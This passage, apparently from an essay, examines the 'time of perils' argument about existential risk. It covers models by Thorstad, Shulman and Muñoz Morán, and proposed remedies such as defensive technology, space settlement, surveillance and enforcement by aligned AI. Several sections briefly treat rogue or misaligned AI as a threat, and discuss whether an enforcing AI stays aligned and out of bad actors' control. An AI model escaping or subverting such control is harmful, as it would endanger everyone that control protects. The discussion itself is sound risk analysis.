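The first term cannot exceed *fv*, the gain in the simple model, so any gain beyond that must come from the second term. The table shows the total gain from cutting this century's risk by 1 per cent of its level when the risk during the window is 20 per cent per century.

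| Later risk per century | Window of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16*v* | 0.09*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.1% | 1.6*v* | 0.83*v* | 0.28*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.01% | 16*v* | 8.2*v* | 2.7*v* | 0.30*v* | 0.01*v* |

With a window of two centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent, the gain is 16 centuries, or 1,600 times what the simple model gives. It falls to 0.30 centuries if the window lasts twenty centuries, and to 0.16 if the later risk is 1 per cent. So the window must be short *and* the later risk extremely low. (Thorstad's own table is for a cut of 10 per cent, so its entries are ten times larger. His text, including the later version, *High risk, low reward*, attaches the top figure of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his table and formula show that it belongs to 0.01 per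 cent.)

The window's length matters so much because each extra century adds another 20 per cent chance of disaster before the safe period begins. Thorstad compares humanity to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she has a 64 per cent chance of a long life afterwards and should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, she is practically certain to die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the days she has left.

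A window also changes how pessimism about the risk affects the value of reducing it. The second term in the formula is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*, which is 50 per cent for a window of two centuries. Up to that point, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable. In the bottom left corner of the table, the gain is 16 centuries at a risk of 20 per cent, but would be only about 2 at a risk of 2 per cent. In a window of twenty centuries, the gain is largest at a risk of 5 per cent, so someone who believes the risk is 20 per cent should expect to achieve less than someone who believes it is 5. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore holds for long windows and permanent danger, but not for short windows.

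How much a longer window reduces the gain from acting this century also depends on the danger being a state risk, which keeps accumulating. If the total risk were 36 per cent however long the window lasted, stretching it from two centuries to twenty would reduce the gain from 16 centuries to 1.4, rather than 0.30. The gain would still fall because action this century could affect only a small part of the danger.

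### Uncertainty, growth and more general models

Nobody knows which row or column of the table is right, and the higher values have the most effect on the expected value. Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, argues that if humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a lastingly safe state, its life expectancy is very long. If the later risk has a 90 per cent chance of being 1 per cent per century and a 10 per cent chance of being 0.01 per cent, the average risk is about 0.9 per cent. At that risk the safe period would be worth 110 centuries, but its expected value across the two cases is 1,089 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Shulman cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates the average over long periods, because value discounted at higher rates soon shrinks to almost nothing.

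A sceptic might give a 1 per cent chance to the short window in the table's bottom left corner and otherwise expect a permanent risk of 20 per cent. That sceptic should value the cut in risk at 0.17 centuries, which is 17 times the figure in the simple model. If the risk after the short window were one in a million per century, the same 1 per cent chance would make the cut worth 16 centuries.

This reply could justify many other conclusions too, since anyone can make a small probability dominate a decision by attaching a large enough future to it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, warns that people who rely on the time of perils hypothesis may have to let probabilities below 1 per cent drive their decisions. Whether that is reasonable is a dispute about decision theory, and resolving it would not provide evidence that the later risk will be low.

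Another reply is that later centuries may be better or more populous than this one. If the *n*th century from now is worth *n* times as much as the present one, the simple model's gain rises from *fv* to *fv*/*r*. If value grows with the square of *n*, the gain is *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². For a relative cut of 1 per cent in a risk of 20 per cent, these gains are only 0.05 and 0.45 present centuries' worth of value. At a risk of 0.2 per cent they are 5 and about 5,000, so growth raises the gain far more for an optimist about risk than for a pessimist.

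Value might even grow with the cube of time if people settled space in every direction at once, because the volume they occupied would grow at that rate. The pessimist's gain would then be about 6 centuries. Thorstad urges caution because demographers expect the human population to shrink, and the expansion would have to start soon to make much difference.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán lets the risk and the value change in any way from year to year. In one example, the annual risk is 0.22 per cent for a century, or 20 per cent in total, and 0.01 per cent after that. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 29 years of the present world. The next table gives his results, in years of the present world, for a much smaller effort that cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent of its level for five years.

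| Path of the risk | Constant value | Value grows steadily | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| One window | 0.009 | 0.9 | 55,000 |
| Two windows | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,000 |
| Gradual decline to a minimum | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.56 |

A window and rapid growth together raise the value of reducing risk about a hundred-millionfold, far more than either does alone. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which summarizes this work, concludes that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which requires many assumptions.

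The value of an effort to reduce risk also depends on how long its effects last. If there is one window and value is constant, effects that last 50 years are worth fifty times as much as effects that last one year. Extending them from 50 to 500 years only slightly more than doubles the value, because the window closes in the meantime. Muñoz Morán thinks few measures would both reduce the risk a lot and last more than 50 years.

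All these calculations treat a prevented catastrophe as prevented for good. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero*, the post Shulman was replying to, objected that it might only be delayed. If police stop a cult from releasing a pathogen but another cult succeeds the following year, the world has gained only one year. The objection is weaker for protections that work against every such group, such as the defences on Shulman's list.

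### Defensive technology

Shulman expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries and gives seven reasons. Four of them are protections that technology and wealth could supply:

- Rich societies could withstand any natural disaster.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere could stop biological attacks.
- Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could live through the nuclear winter.
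- Cheap local production could make supply chains short enough to regrow after a disruption.

His other three reasons are space settlement, aligned AI, and policies that advanced technology keeps stable.

Ord's estimates suggest how complete the protection would have to be. His total risk of one in six per century is about 1,700 times the 0.01 per cent in the bottom row of Thorstad's table. Natural hazards alone, at 1 in 10,000, would equal that level, and nuclear war and climate change, at 1 in 1,000 each, would both be ten times higher. Perfect defences against engineered pandemics would remove a risk of one in thirty but leave a total of about 13 per cent, mostly from AI.

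Ord also puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at about 3 per cent. Sterilising equipment would do nothing against most of them. Local production might help, because it makes it easier for survivors to recover from almost any disruption, and this makes it one of the more valuable items on the list. It would not protect anyone from a hostile AI that was still active.

Thorstad objects that safety technologies can themselves be dangerous. Stopping a large asteroid would require deflecting it, but Ord himself thinks that researching how to do so would be a bad idea, because people are more likely to use the technology to push an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. The objection applies only to some of Shulman's protections, such as new vaccines, because the laboratory work behind them can sometimes be used to make weapons. Clean indoor air has no obvious use as a weapon.

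Thorstad also doubts that governments would pay for anything like the ideal amount of protection, though he considers Aschenbrenner's argument about growing wealth one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis.

### Space settlement

Sagan wrote that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring, for the practical purpose of "staying alive". A disaster that destroyed one planet would leave settlements on other planets intact. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the same view at length, and Elon Musk gives it as one of his main reasons for wanting a colony on Mars.

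Settling another planet would remove most of the natural risk, since an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption is very unlikely to happen on two planets in quick succession. On Ord's figures, that would lower total existential risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The larger risks are man-made, and Thorstad asks whether a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth would really be stymied by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". People could also carry a pathogen to Mars before showing symptoms.

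Suppose humanity has ten self-sufficient settlements, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of dying out in any century. The chance that all ten die out in the same century is about one in ten million, far below anything in Thorstad's table. But if a tenth of the danger comes from threats that can reach every settlement, the risk of losing them all is at least 2 per cent per century, however many there are.

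The distance between star systems would eventually give some protection. Ćirković points out that if nothing travels faster than light, people in one system might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from another. But the nearest star is over four light years away, and a ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach it. Thorstad expects this protection to be many millennia away, which is much too late to help if the window lasts two centuries.

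Rival space settlements might create new dangers. Some writers on space policy argue that expansion into space would increase existential risk, for example through military conflict. Settlement would be a good supplement to other protections, especially against natural hazards, but it could not close the present window soon.

### Wisdom and institutions

To reach what Ord calls existential security, humanity must survive the immediate dangers and build lasting safeguards against later ones. Like Sagan, he thinks the problem is "not so much an excess of technology as a lack of wisdom". He compares humanity to an adolescent who could grow up by acquiring virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Humanity would hold these virtues collectively, through its institutions, without everyone having to become wiser.

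Wiser institutions could reduce nearly every human-made risk, including some that nobody has foreseen, because they would help people notice a danger and act on it. They would help least against dangers that came without warning or that a few people could cause in secret.

Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would reduce the risk so far. He tests two of the virtues, unity and patience. If all countries acted as one, a country with 5 per cent of the world's population would protect twenty times as many people as before, and China and India, with over 15 per cent each, fewer than seven times as many. He infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times more important to large countries. If the risk changed in the same proportion, it would fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, which is still a hundred times too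 high for the bottom row of his table. As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but he thinks voters would reject a government much more patient than they were.

The argument about unity is weaker than it looks, because success in solving a problem need not rise with the problem's importance. The agreement that left smallpox in two laboratories required only modest concern from most governments, but even a large increase in concern might achieve little where rivals can't check each other's promises. Thorstad is right that a general hope for wisdom gives no reason to expect existential risk to fall a thousandfold or more.

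Institutions would also have to last. At a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, the average wait for a catastrophe is a million years, while the Catholic Church, one of the oldest institutions still operating, has existed for about two thousand. No single institution would need to survive the whole million years if each could hand over to a good successor, but the safeguards could lapse at any handover.

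The later risk doesn't have to become very low at once for humanity to be secure, as long as it keeps falling. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first century after the window and falls by a tenth in each century after that. The risks in all those centuries then add up to 10 per cent, so humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Thorstad's model keeps the later risk constant, which makes eventual extinction practically certain. Muñoz Morán finds that if the risk settles at any level above zero, the expected value of the future is finite in all the growth scenarios he considers. If the risk falls towards zero fast enough, the expected value need not be finite.

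### Policing and global governance

Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world relies less on improving people's character. He argues that preventive policing could stop dangerous individuals and small groups, and that effective global governance could stop states from fighting, racing or jointly ruining the environment. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings, and officials review anything suspicious and can send someone to intervene.

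Such a system would target the danger that Sotos modelled, in which very many people could each end civilisation. If a million people could do so, and each had a one in a billion chance of doing it in any year, the risk would be about 10 per cent per century. To reduce that to 0.01 per cent, the police would have to stop all but one in a thousand of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If a billion people could do it, the police could miss only one in a million to reach the same level of risk.

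Real attackers would be very hard to pick out. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officials would have to examine 8,000 innocent people daily. In the first case, an attack would come once in a thousand years on average. Officials would be tempted to stop paying attention, or to treat political opponents as the threat because no real attackers turned up.

Policing individuals would not prevent a war between nuclear powers, so Bostrom wants global governance as well. Some risks would remain even with both. A world government could build a dangerous AI itself, or adopt a technology with a flaw nobody had noticed. Thorstad doesn't discuss surveillance, but his doubts about how far unity could reduce the risk apply here too, though less strongly to a world authority that could inspect and compel, because it would not have to rely on each country's concern for the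 others.

### Enforcement by aligned AI

AI might do this work more reliably than human officials. Shulman expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and he expects AI police to be able to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks the world will probably settle into some stable condition, "bouncing around until it does".

Further comments on *The discount rate is not zero* explain how this might work. Today a rogue AI could multiply because the solar system has enormous unused resources. If aligned AI were using those resources, there might be trillions of AI systems for every human, and a new rogue would be vastly outnumbered. Rival states could build and inspect the enforcing systems together, so that neither had to trust the other's machines.

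This would address more of the danger than any other proposal, since it covers pathogens, war and later AI. One commenter estimated that the remaining risk would be about one in a million per century, of the same order as the risk of meeting an alien civilisation. Another thought misaligned AI alone might carry a risk of 1 to 5 per cent per century. For a two-century window at 20 per cent, the 1 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth 1,600 centuries on the first estimate and between 0.03 and 0.16 centuries on the second.

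Thorstad sets AI aside, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult for a single paper. His case against the time of perils therefore leaves out the route on which many of its defenders rely. David Bernard, who wrote Rethink Priorities' report on the subject, examined that route and listed 18 premises that it may need. Five of them concern whether AI can close the window:

1. It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
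2. It can also stop any misaligned AI that somebody builds later.
3. It stays aligned indefinitely.
4. No bad actor ever gains control of it.
5. No unknown danger arrives that it cannot handle.

Bernard notes that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance, and 0.56 per cent if each had a 75 per cent chance. He warns readers not to take these numbers seriously, and the objection to Mueller's list of twenty obstacles applies here too. The premises are not independent, because an AI that could prevent pandemics and wars could probably also stop rogue AI. Several of them also concern the value of the future, such as whether animals would have good lives, and the window could close even if those were false. By the same calculation, the five premises listed above would have a 3 per cent chance of all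 being true at 50 per cent each, and a 24 per cent chance at 75 per cent each.

The third and fourth premises look hardest to satisfy, because they have to hold for as long as the AI is in charge. Nobody can tell from testing a system this year whether its behaviour will survive a million years of repairs, upgrades and attempts to steal the system. Humanity would also have to build this AI during the window, and building it would be dangerous.

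### Windows without end

The usual explanation for today's high risk is that people have invented powerful new technologies. Thorstad points out that later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Each invention might open a new window just as people learned to manage the dangers of the previous invention.

*The Discount Rate Is Not Zero* defends a version of this view. It argues that old threats persist because nobody can unlearn how to make a bomb, while new ones keep appearing and the barriers to using them keep falling. The post calculates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years, a risk of about 1.2 per cent per century. A commenter added that the danger grows with the number of actors, since a cold war among twenty powers would have 190 pairs of possible enemies, compared with one pair in the last cold war.

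Rethink Priorities calls these windows great filters, and its more general hypothesis allows any number of them. In Muñoz Morán's results, a second window lowers the value of reducing the present risk by only about a fifth, roughly what one would expect if humanity had an 80 per cent chance of surviving that window. A second window in the distant future is therefore no reason to give up on reducing the present risk. If an effort's benefits last 2,000 years, a second window makes the effort more valuable, because it protects people then too.

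An endless series of windows gives a different result. If each later window carries a total risk of 20 per cent and the periods between windows are perfectly safe, the average long-run risk comes entirely from the windows. The next table shows how this affects the value of the same 1 per cent cut if the present window lasts two centuries.

| A new window opens every | Average risk per century | Value of the cut |
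|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 2.2% | 0.07*v* |
| 10,000 years | 0.22% | 0.72*v* |
| 100,000 years | 0.02% | 7.2*v* |

If dangerous inventions arrive once in a thousand years, closing the present window gains little beyond the next few thousand years.

But dangerous inventions might eventually run out, since the laws of physics may permit only a limited number of ways to destroy a civilisation. Shulman's idea that the world will settle down is also somewhat plausible, because unstable conditions eventually give way to stable ones. Extinction is also stable, though, and so is a tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

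### When the remedy is the catastrophe

A world government that could watch everybody and never lose power might prevent extinction but deprive humanity of most of its potential, which would also be an existential catastrophe. This would be an example of *lock-in*, in which some set of values or rulers becomes so secure that later generations can't change it.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger of a lasting totalitarian world government in 2008. Totalitarian governments in the twentieth century weakened when their leaders died and less committed successors took over, and when their people could see that life was better abroad. People living under a totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to compare with their own, and technology might prolong the leaders' lives and make dissent easier to detect. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government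 would arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

AI could remove another weakness, the need for soldiers and police who are willing to obey. Bernard asks which freedoms people would have to give up for the security that aligned AI provides, and when that loss would become unacceptable. The result could be terrible even if the rulers weren't cruel. If the governments of 1800 had been able to enforce their laws forever, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. If nobody could corrupt an enforcement system for a billion years, people couldn't fix its mistakes in that time either, unless its makers had built in a way to change it, which someone could then abuse.

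Suppose humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving without a global surveillance system and a 95 per cent chance with one. Let *L* be the chance that the system turns into a permanent tyranny, given that humanity survives. The system then improves the odds of a good future only if

0.95 × (1 − *L*) > 0.70

which means that *L* must be below 26 per cent. If windows really did follow one another without end, the 70 per cent would shrink towards zero over time, and almost any value of *L* short of certainty would seem acceptable. So the belief that technology will always bring new dangers is also the best argument for a permanent global power. That is a reason to demand very good evidence for it before anyone acts on it, since a mistake could never be undone.

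Narrower controls carry less of this risk. An international body could inspect DNA companies and the largest computing centres without putting cameras in people's homes. Governments could also give its powers an expiry date, so that each generation had to renew them. But the powers could then lapse, and Bostrom used "easy nukes" to argue that some technologies might be so easy to use that no narrow control would work. It is therefore worth finding out early whether humanity will encounter such a technology.

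### Mapping dangerous technologies in advance

One proposal, attributed to Ćirković, is to map dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. This would be like finding out which balls in Bostrom's urn are black without drawing them. A useful map would include estimates of how soon each technology might arrive, how many people could use it, what would defend against it and how long that defence would take to build. If the defence would take twenty years and the danger was fifteen years away, governments would know they had to start at once or try to delay the danger.

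The early warning about mirror life shows that this can work for a single technology. A map would shorten the window by letting people start work on defences sooner. It might also make broad surveillance unnecessary, if it showed that only a few materials or machines needed monitoring.

Like that warning, a map would show attackers what to aim for. Keeping it secret would help somewhat, but the engineers building the defences would need to know what they were defending against. Researchers could publish the general protections and restrict the details of the threats, though outsiders would then find it hard to check whether the threats were real.

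A map also could not include dangers nobody has thought of. But if independent groups kept searching and nearly always found dangers already on the map, that would be some evidence that the number of dangers is limited and that the later risk could be low. If every search found something new, it would be much harder to believe that this window is the last.
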